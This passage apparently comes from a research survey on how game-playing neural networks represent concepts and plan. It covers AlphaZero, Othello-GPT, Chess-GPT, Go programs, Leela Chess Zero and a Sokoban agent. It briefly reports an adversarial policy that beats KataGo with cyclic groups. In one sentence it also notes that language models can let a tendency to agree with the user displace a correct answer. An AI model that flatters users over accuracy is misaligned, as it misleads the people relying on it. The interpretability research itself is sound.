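They started instead from the continuations that AlphaZero's search compares. The version of the study published in 2025 assumes that a concept is a direction v in the network's activations, and that the concept is more strongly present in the continuation AlphaZero prefers than in those it rejects. They looked for a direction with few non-zero entries that satisfies

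v·z_t⁺ ≥ v·z_t⁻ for every step t

where z_t⁺ and z_t⁻ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and the rejected continuation. For plans that avoid something, they reversed the inequality. No human labels are involved.

They then kept only the directions whose concepts were both teachable and novel. A concept was teachable if a second network that lacked it played positions involving it better after training on examples. It was novel if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but missing from human ones.

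In one example, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's king, and most players would continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen and moves its pieces to the other side of the board. The researchers describe the idea roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying.

The researchers therefore taught the concepts by example. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to find the best move in a set of positions. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions using the same concepts. The share of their moves that matched AlphaZero's rose for all four, from 0 to 42 per cent, 33 to 58, 25 to 42 and 38 to 44.

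Each grandmaster saw only 36 to 48 puzzles in total, so the individual gains are uncertain. On a set of 16 puzzles, for instance, a rise from 38 to 44 per cent would be one extra correct answer. Practice or easier puzzles in the second set could also have raised scores, and four players are too few to rule this out. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

If the result holds, a direction that nobody can name may still contain something a person can learn. That would help chess players but be only partly useful for interpretability, because people still couldn't read the direction itself. The grandmasters learned from positions and moves, without having to interpret the direction.

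### Othello-GPT and the wrong labels

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move from a list of earlier ones. After training on millions of randomly generated games, it predicted legal moves almost every time, without ever being given the board.

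The researchers used probes to test whether the Othello model tracked the board. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty were wrong more than 20 per cent of the time, not much better than on an untrained network. Non-linear probes were wrong less than 2 per cent of the time at the best layer. When the researchers adjusted the activations until the non-linear probe classified a disc differently, the model's predictions mostly changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The model therefore represented the board and used that representation to predict moves, but apparently in a form that linear probes could not decode accurately.

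Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move, rather than by its colour. With these labels, linear probes reached over 99 per cent accuracy in the later layers. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules are the same for each, so "mine" and "yours" are more useful to it than the colours.

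A little algebra shows why the original linear probes failed. Let u be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. The disc's colour is then

colour = u × p

with 1 for black and −1 for white. Suppose the network stores u along one direction. A linear probe can read the colour from it on Black's turns, but the same probe gives the opposite answer on White's. Over a whole game, these errors roughly cancel the correct answers. A non-linear probe can multiply u by p, so it succeeds by doing part of the computation itself.

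Nanda and colleagues also edited the network's representation of the board by changing activations along the linear directions, and this worked about as well as the earlier, more complicated edits. AlphaZero's designers had avoided the problem because the network's input always shows the board from the perspective of the player to move.

A linear probe can therefore fail because the researcher tested for the wrong variable, or because the network stores the information in a form that linear methods miss, as Csordás and colleagues' smallest recurrent networks did. The probe's score alone does not distinguish these cases.

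Finding the board in the network also doesn't show how the network computes it. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) argues that the model relies on many small rules, each covering a few squares, instead of one general procedure for flipping discs. If so, describing how the network computes the board may take far longer than describing what it represents.

### Chess-GPT and the grading of sparse autoencoders

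*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended this work to games between people. Karvonen trained a 50-million-parameter transformer, often called Chess-GPT, to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. Linear probes identified the contents of the board's squares with about 99 per cent accuracy. When Karvonen removed a piece from the model's internal representation of the board, most of the moves it then chose were legal without that piece.

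The model also estimated how strong the players were, which helps predict their moves. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised its win rate by up to 2.6 times. Steering can therefore work in a game-playing network, although this one was built and trained like a language model.

Othello-GPT and Chess-GPT also offer a way to grade sparse autoencoders, because a researcher can list thousands of facts about a board, such as "there is a knight on f3". Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, checked how many of these facts had a matching feature:

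coverage = (1/N) Σ_g max_i F1(i, g)

Each fact was paired with the feature whose activity matched it best, as measured by F1. F1 combines precision, the share of the feature's active positions where the fact is true, with recall, the share of positions with that fact where the feature is active. For example, if a feature is active in 60 of the 100 positions with a knight on f3 and in 20 positions without one, its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.67.

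A second measure was how much of the board could be reconstructed from features with a precision of at least 95 per cent. Sparse autoencoders trained on the real models did far better than those trained on a network with random weights, but worse than linear probes. The comparison favours the probes because they were trained on the correct answers. Both measures also count only facts on the researchers' list, so a feature for one of the unnamed concepts that Schut and colleagues looked for would not raise the score.

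Naming features may be harder in chess than in text. *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (Press and Golubev, 2026) tested whether language models could find what a set of chess positions had in common. Each model was given four positions in which one side had kept an advantage and four in which that side had lost it, and had to write a rule that separated them. The researchers then tested the rule on 24 new positions, including some that closely resembled the favourable ones but had lost the advantage. A rule's score was its accuracy on the group of positions where it did worst.

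Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 6.2 per cent. Their rules often relied on incidental details, such as whether White's queen stood on its starting square. Scores rose to 29.6 and 20.5 per cent when the models first built a list of general rules and checked each one against 200,000 positions. Press and Golubev explained chess programs' moves without looking at any network's activations. But someone labelling a feature faces much the same problem, so automated labels for a chess network would need careful testing.

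### The thin record on Go

Only a few studies have examined what Go networks represent. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) used people's comments on games to train linear probes, which predicted from a network's activations whether a comment would mention a particular Go term. The probes worked on a network trained to imitate people and on one trained by reinforcement learning, and worked best in the later layers. This suggests that some human concepts are present in Go networks too, although a comment is a much noisier label than a formula applied to every position.

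*Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model* (Du, 2023) applied a method similar to the logit lens to Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero. The network has many channels, each with one number for every point on the board, and some channels kept a recognisable meaning from layer to layer. The network also used the top edge of the board to store information about whether to pass, and checkerboard patterns to store information about who was winning. A researcher looking only for patterns that Go players recognise would probably have missed both.

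Du also examined ladders, in which one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board. A single stone far away can decide whether the group escapes. Du used interventions to find a small set of components that caused the network to predict escape or capture. This is some of the most detailed causal evidence from a Go network, but it concerns one pattern in one program.

The best-known failure of a Go program still has no confirmed explanation. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent that beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, in more than 97 per cent of games when KataGo ran at superhuman settings. The opponent won mainly by getting KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, called a cyclic group, and then surrounding it. KataGo rated its position as winning until it was too late to save the stones. People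 could learn the same trick.

One hypothesis is that the network miscounts liberties, the empty points next to a group. A group is captured when it has none left. A network might count them by passing a running total from each stone to the next. The total would stop at the end of a line of stones, but in a ring it could return to where it started and be counted again, so that a group with three liberties appeared to have six. This would explain why KataGo rates ring-shaped groups as safe, but no published study appears to have traced the error to particular components. The hypothesis should be testable, since liberties can be counted exactly and the counts used to train a probe.

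Convolution alone does not seem to cause the vulnerability to cyclic attacks. Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of a convolutional network, and it was vulnerable too. The two kinds of network may use the same faulty method or fail in different ways, and we cannot tell which from their lost games alone.

### Do the concepts survive unfamiliar positions?

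Cyclic groups are rare in ordinary games, so a concept that works on familiar positions might fail on them. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, looked for a similar problem in chess. They studied a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without search but is much worse at Chess960, a variant that starts with the back-row pieces shuffled. The rules are otherwise nearly the same, but memorised openings are of little use.

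The researchers trained probes for six strategic concepts on standard positions and tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that experts had labelled. The table gives the percentage accuracy of sparse linear probes, the most successful kind.

| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960, probe trained on standard chess | Chess960, probe trained on Chess960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queenside pawn advance | 83.3 | 76.5 | 74.2 |
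| Kingside pawn advance | 84.6 | 75.8 | 68.7 |
| Centre control | 77.2 | 72.9 | 74.6 |
| Knight outposts | 83.6 | 72.4 | 72.5 |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.3 | 71.3 | 65.6 |
| Central pawn play | 85.7 | 74.6 | 76.5 |

In unfamiliar positions, accuracy fell for every concept and with all three kinds of probe. The falls ranged from about 1.5 to 12 percentage points, smaller than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract. The probes could still detect most of what they had detected in familiar positions.

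Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns instead of abstract understanding. The results fit this conclusion, but they may also reflect a problem with the probe. A probe trained on standard positions can learn details that happen to accompany a concept there, even if the model represents the concept the same way in standard chess and Chess960. Training a new probe on Chess960 should fix this. It mostly didn't, but that probe had only 40 examples of each concept.

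The concepts also became harder to read in deeper layers, with accuracy dropping from 70–85 per cent in the early layers to 50–65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues describe the later layers as "alien". McGrath and colleagues saw a similar decline for some concepts in AlphaZero and suggested more ordinary explanations, such as the network discarding information it has already used.

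Litman's results also suggest that late layers can be readable. He studied Maia-3, an eight-layer transformer that takes a rating as input and imitates a player of that strength. He removed each attention head in turn and measured the effect on the score of a knight fork, which attacked the king and queen at once. As he raised the rating from 700 to 2500, the average depth of the heads that mattered increased by 0.88 layers, and two late heads came to account for 30 per cent of the total effect.

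Maia-3 has one token for each square, so Litman could draw a head's attention directly on the board. One of the two late heads followed the pattern of a knight's moves, linking a valuable piece to squares from which a knight could attack it and another piece at the same time. Litman based this interpretation on inspecting attention maps and presents it as a first attempt. He also found through measurements that the important heads can change when only an input changes, so a circuit found at one skill setting may be incomplete at another.

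## Does a chess network look ahead, and does looking ahead decide its move?

The network in Leela Chess Zero, one of the strongest chess programs, looks ahead in at least some difficult puzzles. It represents the move it would play on its next turn, and that information affects the move it chooses now. But look-ahead does not always decide the move. In thousands of other puzzles, the network ranks the winning move first partway through its layers but ranks another move first in its output, even though the signs of look-ahead remain.

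Leela is modelled on AlphaZero, but the network in these experiments is a transformer. The experiments therefore test whether interpretability tools carry over to a new task and a new kind of training, not to a new architecture. Some other versions of Leela are convolutional networks like AlphaZero's and have no attention heads, so researchers could repeat only part of this work on them.

### One token for each square

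Leela normally combines its network with a tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network without the search, so it chose each move in a single pass. The network has 15 layers with 24 attention heads each and, by their count, 109 million parameters.

The network treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, giving it its own vector in the residual stream. Unlike tokens in most language models, every square can attend to every other. To score a move, the network uses only the final vectors at two squares, the one the piece leaves (s) and the one it lands on (t):

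score(s → t) = a_s · b_t

Small MLPs compute a_s and b_t from those two vectors, and a final step turns the scores of all legal moves into probabilities.

This layout makes the network easier to study, because a researcher interested in a rook move to h4 can start with the vector for h4. Language models rarely have such an obvious starting point. Lindsey and colleagues needed an attribution graph to discover that Claude chose its rhymes at the line break.

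The network learned to predict each move's share of the visits in tree searches run by an earlier version of Leela. It therefore has to approximate the result of a search in one pass, without running the search. It could do this with many rules of thumb, such as "a knight attacking two pieces at once is usually good", or it could work out some future moves internally. A Leela policy network playing without search has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, which is far above most amateurs but below the best players.

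### A knight sacrifice on g6

In one puzzle that Jenner and colleagues used, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to capture it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers count each side's turn as one move, so the knight move is the first and the rook move is the third. If the network looks ahead, it should hold information about the rook move while choosing the knight move, and that information should affect the choice.

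They guessed that this information would be on h4, the third move's target square, because the network scores its immediate move from the squares involved. To test this, they needed positions that rules of thumb would not solve. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line. They kept the roughly 22,500 puzzles in which a much smaller Leela network gave each of the winning side's moves at most 10 per cent probability, the main network gave each at least 50 per cent, and the opponent's reply was fairly predictable.

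Activation patching also needs a second board, but an arbitrary change to the first could alter activations throughout the network for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. The researchers therefore generated a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn or moving a piece. They kept changes that reduced Leela's probability for the winning move to below 10 per cent but did little to lower the smaller network's. Of these, they chose the one that altered the smaller network's output least. The resulting difference between the boards should be one that Leela detects but that simple rules would not capture.

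They ran Leela on the original board and replaced the vector of one square at one layer with its counterpart from the altered board. They measured the effect as the fall in the log odds of the winning move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the move's probability. In the knight puzzle, the boards differed on h6, and patching that square had the largest effect in the early layers. In the middle layers h4 became important, and in the late layers g6 dominated, which is one of the two squares from which the network scores the knight move.

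The rest of the dataset followed the same pattern. At layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The researchers compared this with the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares other than the altered one and the targets of the first and third moves. That effect averaged 0.55, enough to cut 50 per cent to about 37 per cent. Picking the largest of the 61 effects raises the comparison figure, so the remaining gap is good evidence that the third move's square is unusually important.

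### How the information reaches the first move

The researchers then patched attention heads one at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, its highest attention weight ran from the first move's target square to the third's, so in the example it would copy information from h4 to g6. Setting that weight to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of puzzles, a large effect for one of the network's roughly 1.5 million attention weights. In most puzzles the effect was smaller, so other routes must carry much of the information.

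Other heads appear to work out what a future move would achieve. The researchers inspected attention patterns and found that 78 of the 360 heads attend along the legal moves of a knight, bishop or rook. If the third move put a rook on h4, for example, they stopped the rook heads from reading h4, except for the link back to the square the rook came from. This should hide what a rook on h4 attacks without hiding the move itself. In puzzles whose best line continued past the third move, such interventions lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of cases. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

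A probe provided the third piece of evidence. It takes the first move from Leela's output and scores every square y as a possible target for the third move. For the knight puzzle, the score is

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_g6)

where h_y is the vector at square y, and U and V are learned matrices. The form copies the way an attention head compares queries with keys. On puzzles kept out of its training, the probe found the right square 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. A probe trained on a copy of Leela with random weights managed 15 per cent, so the probe was not working out most of the answer itself.

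These results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles, because information about later moves is present and changing it changes the move the network chooses. They provide little evidence about ordinary positions, where rules of thumb may be enough. Puzzles are already unusual positions, and the filters kept only one in forty. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, in 83 per cent of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. When the two squares differed, most effects were weaker, and the key weight in L12H12 mattered less than the head's other 4,095 weights combined. Jenner and colleagues also do not describe the exact algorithm, so they leave unexplained how the network establishes that a rook on h4 would give checkmate.

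### Longer lines and a second candidate

Cruz (2025) studied the same network in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that its look-ahead depends heavily on the kind of puzzle. He labelled each puzzle by which squares its successive moves land on. The knight sacrifice is a 112 because the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. L12H12 mattered most in 112 puzzles. In 123 puzzles, where all three moves land on different squares, no single head had a strong effect. L12H12 also mattered more when the line ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, mattered more when it did not.

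In some puzzles, the network also looks ahead to the fifth move. Patching that move's target square had a strong effect in 11223 puzzles, where captures on two different squares might come before the final move. It had almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the fifth move lands on the same square as the fourth. Effects for the third move followed a similar order across puzzle groups, which led Cruz to suggest that the network reuses one mechanism at different distances. The evidence for the seventh move is much weaker. Patching its target square had a small effect in most groups, and a probe located the square only slightly better than one trained on a random network.

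Reusing a mechanism would be efficient, but the dependence on patterns could also mean that the network has learned a set of tactical templates, each linking a first move to a later one, without a general procedure for following the consequences of any move. Cruz says he cannot tell from his results whether the network plans or does sophisticated pattern matching. He proposes testing it on chess with slightly different rules, which might help because learned templates should then work less well.

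A program that searches also has to compare several lines, and Jenner and colleagues tested only one. Cruz looked for puzzles where Leela gave each of two first moves at least 30 per cent probability, and where the rest of each line was clear. About 600 of four million puzzles qualified. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, so the network seems to carry information about both continuations.

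This is weaker evidence of search than it appears, because the probabilities of all legal moves must add up to 1. Anything that lowers one candidate's score therefore raises the probability of the others. The network could evaluate each line separately and compare the moves only when it converts their scores into probabilities. The samples were also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each reported group. Nobody has yet shown that the network explores a branching set of continuations and revises its choice based on what it finds.

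### Replacing attention as well as the MLPs

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to break the whole computation into features without choosing concepts in advance. They studied BT4, a different and larger Leela transformer. They used transcoders for the MLPs and a similar method, low-rank sparse attention, for the attention heads. Each attention feature moves a single number between squares:

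z_i = Σ_j A_ij (w · x_j)

Here x_j is the vector at square j, w is the direction the feature reads, and A_ij is how much square i attends to square j. The terms of the sum show which squares supplied the information. Every layer has 16,384 features of each kind, and 30 of each kind are active at each square.

Lin and colleagues removed a feature, let the rest of the network run normally and recorded what changed. Their measurements therefore include any effect on what the network attends to, which circuit tracing holds fixed. The replacements captured more than 60 per cent of the variance in every layer, but they are imperfect copies and could be missing a good deal of the computation in the worst layers.

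Three chess players rated how consistently each feature responded to the same thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and the network's own MLP neurons 2.05. The players did not see which squares the attention features drew information from, which may have lowered those features' ratings. Sparse features therefore seem to respond more consistently than neurons in chess, although three raters is a small sample.

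Chess also allows a stricter check than ratings, because a program can test whether a rule holds on a given square. Lin and colleagues wrote rules for some of the features and measured each feature's precision and recall against its rule. The table gives examples as percentages.

| What the feature is thought to mark | Layer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 0 | 100 | 100 |
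| A piece that a pawn can capture | 6 | 97.0 | 86.6 |
| An exchange of queens | 5 | 74.6 | 49.5 |
| A square where the queen or a rook gives checkmate | 13 | 64.5 | 75.2 |
| A rook or queen lost because of a check | 3 | 71.5 | 11.6 |

The labels are accurate for simple facts about the board but much less so for tactics. Lin and colleagues think low recall usually means a feature covers a narrower case than its label. The checkmate label is weaker than its scores suggest, because the rule tested only whether the square would give check. Lin and colleagues also selected which features to list, and they say others remain hard to interpret. Language models could not reliably label the features, which fits Press and Golubev's finding that such models are poor at identifying what a set of chess positions has in common.

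For one position, the method traced the same winning moves as in Jenner and colleagues' example, a knight sacrifice on g6 and then a rook move to h4. Features for a rook attack were active on h4, and an attention feature in layer 14 carried information from there to g6. A different method applied to a different network therefore gave a similar account of look-ahead, though only in this one case.

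Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 features that most influenced each of BT4's two most likely moves. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features (a Jaccard index of 7.05 per cent, against 0.17 per cent for randomly chosen features). When the network strongly favoured one move, the index fell to 1.63 per cent. This suggests that BT4 evaluates candidate moves largely in parallel. It also fits the simpler reading of Cruz's two-line experiment, which is that the network scores each line separately and compares them only at the end.

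### A missed checkmate

BT4 solves 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles, so its failures are surprising. In one position, White's queen can checkmate by capturing a pawn on h7. BT4 gave that move a probability of 28.8 per cent, compared with 35.8 per cent for a pawn capture on g7 and 26.1 per cent for another queen capture.

The traced features represented the main facts needed to find the checkmate. Three attention features indicated that White's bishop on d3 controls h7, and a fourth marked the squares that Black's rook defended, which did not include h7. When the researchers copied the fourth feature's activity onto h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the checkmate fell to 9.3 per cent.

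A white pawn on g2 caused the failure, although it seems irrelevant to the checkmate. Taking the pawn off the board raised the checkmate's probability to 91.7 per cent. Leaving it on the board but removing the feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6 per cent. One interpretable feature on one square therefore accounts for nearly all of the pawn's effect.

The explanation of why the pawn matters is less convincing. Lin and colleagues argue that with the pawn present, the network treats the queen on h3 as protected and the position as stable, which favours a cautious move. But changing the feature linked to the queen's protection raised the checkmate's probability by only 3.6 percentage points, and making g7 look vulnerable lowered the probability of the rival pawn capture by only 3.2 points. Removing the pawn feature had raised the checkmate's probability by about 62 points,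 so most of the pawn's effect on the final move is still unexplained.

### Solutions that disappear before the output

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found many cases where the network failed even though an earlier layer had already picked out the right move. They studied the same network as Jenner and colleagues, though they put its size at about 95 million parameters. To see which move each layer would choose, they adapted the logit lens. Leela rescales its residual stream after every attention and MLP step, so an intermediate vector is not in the format the output stage needs. They therefore applied the remaining rescaling steps to the vector, with the later layers' contributions set to zero.

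The resulting moves were often recognisable as chess ideas. In one puzzle, the top choice was a queen move at the input, a greedy capture in the early layers, a check by layer 9 and a quiet rook move at layer 12. The winning knight sacrifice became the top choice only at the final output. In games between the layers, the rating rose from 351 at the input to about 1,000 in the middle layers, 1,670 just before the last layer and 2,268 at the output.

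In other puzzles, the network ranked the winning move first at an intermediate layer but not at the end. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. They also required the network to find the rest of the winning line once given the first move. In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network chose a quiet move instead. A separate part of the network estimates who will win, and in 97 per cent of cases it rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the chosen move.

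After the last attention step, when only the final layer's MLP could change the answer, 63.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles were still solved. This makes it less likely that one of the many layers had merely put the right move first by luck. All three of Jenner and colleagues' tests also showed look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square had an unusually large effect, though smaller than in solved puzzles. In 61.6 per cent of cases, the key weight in L12H12 mattered more than the head's other weights combined. Probes located the third move's target with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles.

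### A preference for safe play

Because the network so often replaced a sacrifice with a quiet move, Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its late layers favour safety. They measured this with the same Stockfish formulas that McGrath and colleagues used to probe AlphaZero. For a concept c, such as the safety of one's own king, they calculated how much a layer's chosen moves would change it on average:

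Δc_ℓ = Σ_m π_ℓ(m) × [c(after m) − c(before)]

where π_ℓ(m) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m. Suppose a quiet move improves king safety by 10 points and a sacrifice reduces it by 20. A layer that gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 scores 7 − 6 = 1. If a later layer changes the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, its score rises to 9 − 2 = 7.

Some caution is sensible in ordinary positions as well as puzzles, since most sacrifices lose. Leela's early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while its later layers put more weight on protecting its own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then steered the network against this tendency, using directions computed from positions in general play, not from puzzles. Reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13 worked best, recovering 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles.

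On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering led the network to solve 519 more and fail 129 that it had previously solved. Steering in random directions had much less effect, so the direction matters. But the steered network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that had not been solved at any layer, so the steering does more than restore suppressed solutions. It may simply make the network more aggressive, which helps on puzzles because their winning moves are so often sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge this bias in the puzzles and say they have not worked out how the network implements its preference for safety. The steering shows that a cautious tendency contributes to the failures, but not exactly how it displaces the right move.

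The training objective does not seem to be the cause. The kind of search that generates Leela's training data ranked the correct move first in 99.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. If these positions had appeared in training, the network would have learned to play the winning move, but they probably never did. The network seems to have applied a pattern of play that works in most games but fails in these positions. Removing the last layer would not fix this, because that layer improves the network's play overall.

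### Finding an algorithm is not enough to predict a move

Jenner and colleagues' interventions showed that look-ahead affects Leela's choice, but they used only puzzles that the network solves. The forgotten puzzles show that Leela often doesn't play a winning sacrifice even when look-ahead has identified it. To predict the move, a researcher would also need to know what else contributes to the move's score, including the final MLP, and by how much.

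A wrong move is also poor evidence that the network could not find the right one. An evaluator who saw only Leela's outputs would conclude that it cannot solve these puzzles, but the solution often ranks first one layer before the end. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar findings in language models, where a correct answer can be read from a middle layer before false examples in the prompt or a tendency to agree with the user displaces it.

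Given enough time, Leela's tree search finds the solutions to the forgotten puzzles, though the search is slower because the final layer ranks other moves higher. A network that chooses its move in a single pass has no search to correct this mistake.

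## How does a recurrent agent plan in the puzzle game Sokoban?

One recurrent agent trained on Sokoban plans by drawing routes on an internal map of the board. It starts routes at the boxes and at their target squares, extends many of them at once, drops those that run into walls, and follows the strongest one left. Researchers traced this process down to the network's weights, so they understand it in more detail than Leela's look-ahead. They succeeded largely because the network is laid out like the board, which might not be true of a large recurrent agent.

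### The game and the agent

In Sokoban, a player walks around a grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player cannot pull, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there and the level becomes unsolvable. The standard levels have four boxes and four targets on a 10-by-10 grid with walls around the edge. An agent gains 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

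Arthur Guez, Mehdi Mirza and colleagues introduced the agent, called a DRC (Deep Repeating ConvLSTM), in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It is model-free, and nobody programmed it to search. Most later research uses DRC(3,3), which has three recurrent layers and runs the full stack three times per move. The last layer's output goes back into the first, so each move gets nine layers of computation in sequence, in addition to any computation carried over in the state from earlier moves.

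Each layer's state contains 32 grids, called channels, with one number for every square of the board. To update a square, the layer reads the three-by-three block around it, using the same small sets of weights, called kernels, everywhere on the board:

c_new = f ⊙ c_old + i ⊙ j

h = o ⊙ tanh(c_new)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying grids square by square. The layer computes the gates i, j, f and o from the board, the output of the layer before it and its own previous output h. The gate f sets how much of the old memory c the layer keeps, while i and j together determine what it adds. After the third run, a small MLP converts the last layer's h into a probability for each of the four moves.

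### Signs of planning in its behaviour

Guez and colleagues argued that the agent plans, partly because it solves more levels when it has extra time. Researchers give it this time by repeatedly showing it the opening position before it can move, and each repeat is called a "thinking step". Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC(3,3) with 1.29 million parameters. Six thinking steps raised its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6 to 81.3 per cent, partly by keeping it from acting too soon. On levels that it solved only with the extra steps, it otherwise pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early.

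The agent sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, usually near the start of a level, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 of these cycles. Giving the agent six thinking steps at the start of a level removed about 75 per cent of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced a cycle with the same number of thinking steps, the agent followed its original path for at least the next 30 steps in at least 60 per cent of levels. They also retrained the agent to let it stand still for a smaller penalty, and it then did much of its waiting by standing still. Most of the cycles therefore seem to give the agent more time to compute.

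None of this shows what the agent does with the extra thinking time. An agent using a large set of rules of thumb might also give better answers after more passes through its layers. More time can also hurt, since the agent solves one level with up to 16 thinking steps but fails it with 32 or more.

### Reading a plan one square at a time

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan inside another DRC(3,3) that they had trained. For every square, they asked from which direction the player would next step onto it, and in which direction a box would next leave it. The possible answers to each question were up, down, left, right and never. They took the correct answers from what the agent went on to do, so the answers did not depend on anyone's idea of a good solution.

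A linear probe then scored each answer k at square (x, y):

score_k = w_k · g(x, y)

Here g(x, y) is the vector of 32 numbers in one layer's memory c at that square, and w_k is a learned vector. With five possible answers, the probe has only 160 weights. It did far better than the same kind of probe applied to the raw board. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to its input hardly helped, which suggests that the network stores its plans for a square at that square's position in the state.

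When Bush and colleagues drew the probe's outputs as arrows, they usually saw connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, with several growing at the same time. In some levels the agent first planned a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Over 15 extra passes through the layers, the arrows predicted the agent's actions steadily better. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans was weaker because it rested on the researchers' interpretation of examples like these.

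The researchers tested whether the plan affects behaviour on levels built with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction vector to a square at the start of the long route until the player or box had passed it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. Edits to the player's route succeeded in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's route succeeded in 56, 73 and 81 per cent of cases for the three layers. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34 per cent of cases for the player and 4 to 32 per cent for boxes, and results differed widely between vectors. There were 200 levels of each type, but they came from only 25 designs, rotated and reflected.

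Taufeeque and colleagues ran a harder test on standard levels from the most difficult set. They used probes to change the direction the agent planned for a box or the player at its current square. The agent's behaviour changed as intended in 49.3 per cent of cases with the box probe and 7.1 per cent with the player probe. Many failures seemed to occur because the new direction would have trapped a box, so the researchers also counted how often at least one of the three alternative directions worked. This happened in 82.5 per cent of cases for boxes and 20.7 per cent for the player. The box routes appear to be the main plan, and the player's route mostly follows from them.

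An agent can plan without searching, which Taufeeque and colleagues define as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and choosing the one with the highest value. They could not find where the network stored a value for each plan, and the number of thinking steps a level needed did not track how many positions A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search in this sense. A year later, several of the same researchers examined the network's weights and found something much closer to search.

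### Ninety-six channels

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, studied the 2024 network again. It has three layers of 32 channels, and these 96 channels are few enough for people to inspect each one and guess what it marks. To test a guess, the researchers edited the channel to try to make the agent take a different move from the one it was about to take. The last column of the table gives the percentage of cases in which this succeeded for at least one alternative move.

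| Channel group | What it marks | Channels | Successful edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | The direction in which a box will leave a square | 20 | 86.3 |
| Player movement | The direction in which the player will leave a square | 10 | 53.2 |
| Combined path | Movement in two or more directions | 29 | – |
| Next action, on the grid | The next move, at the player's square | 4 | 98.9 |
| Next action, pooled | The next move, at every square | 4 | 99.7 |
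| Objects | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the player | 8 | – |
| No label | Unknown | 21 | – |

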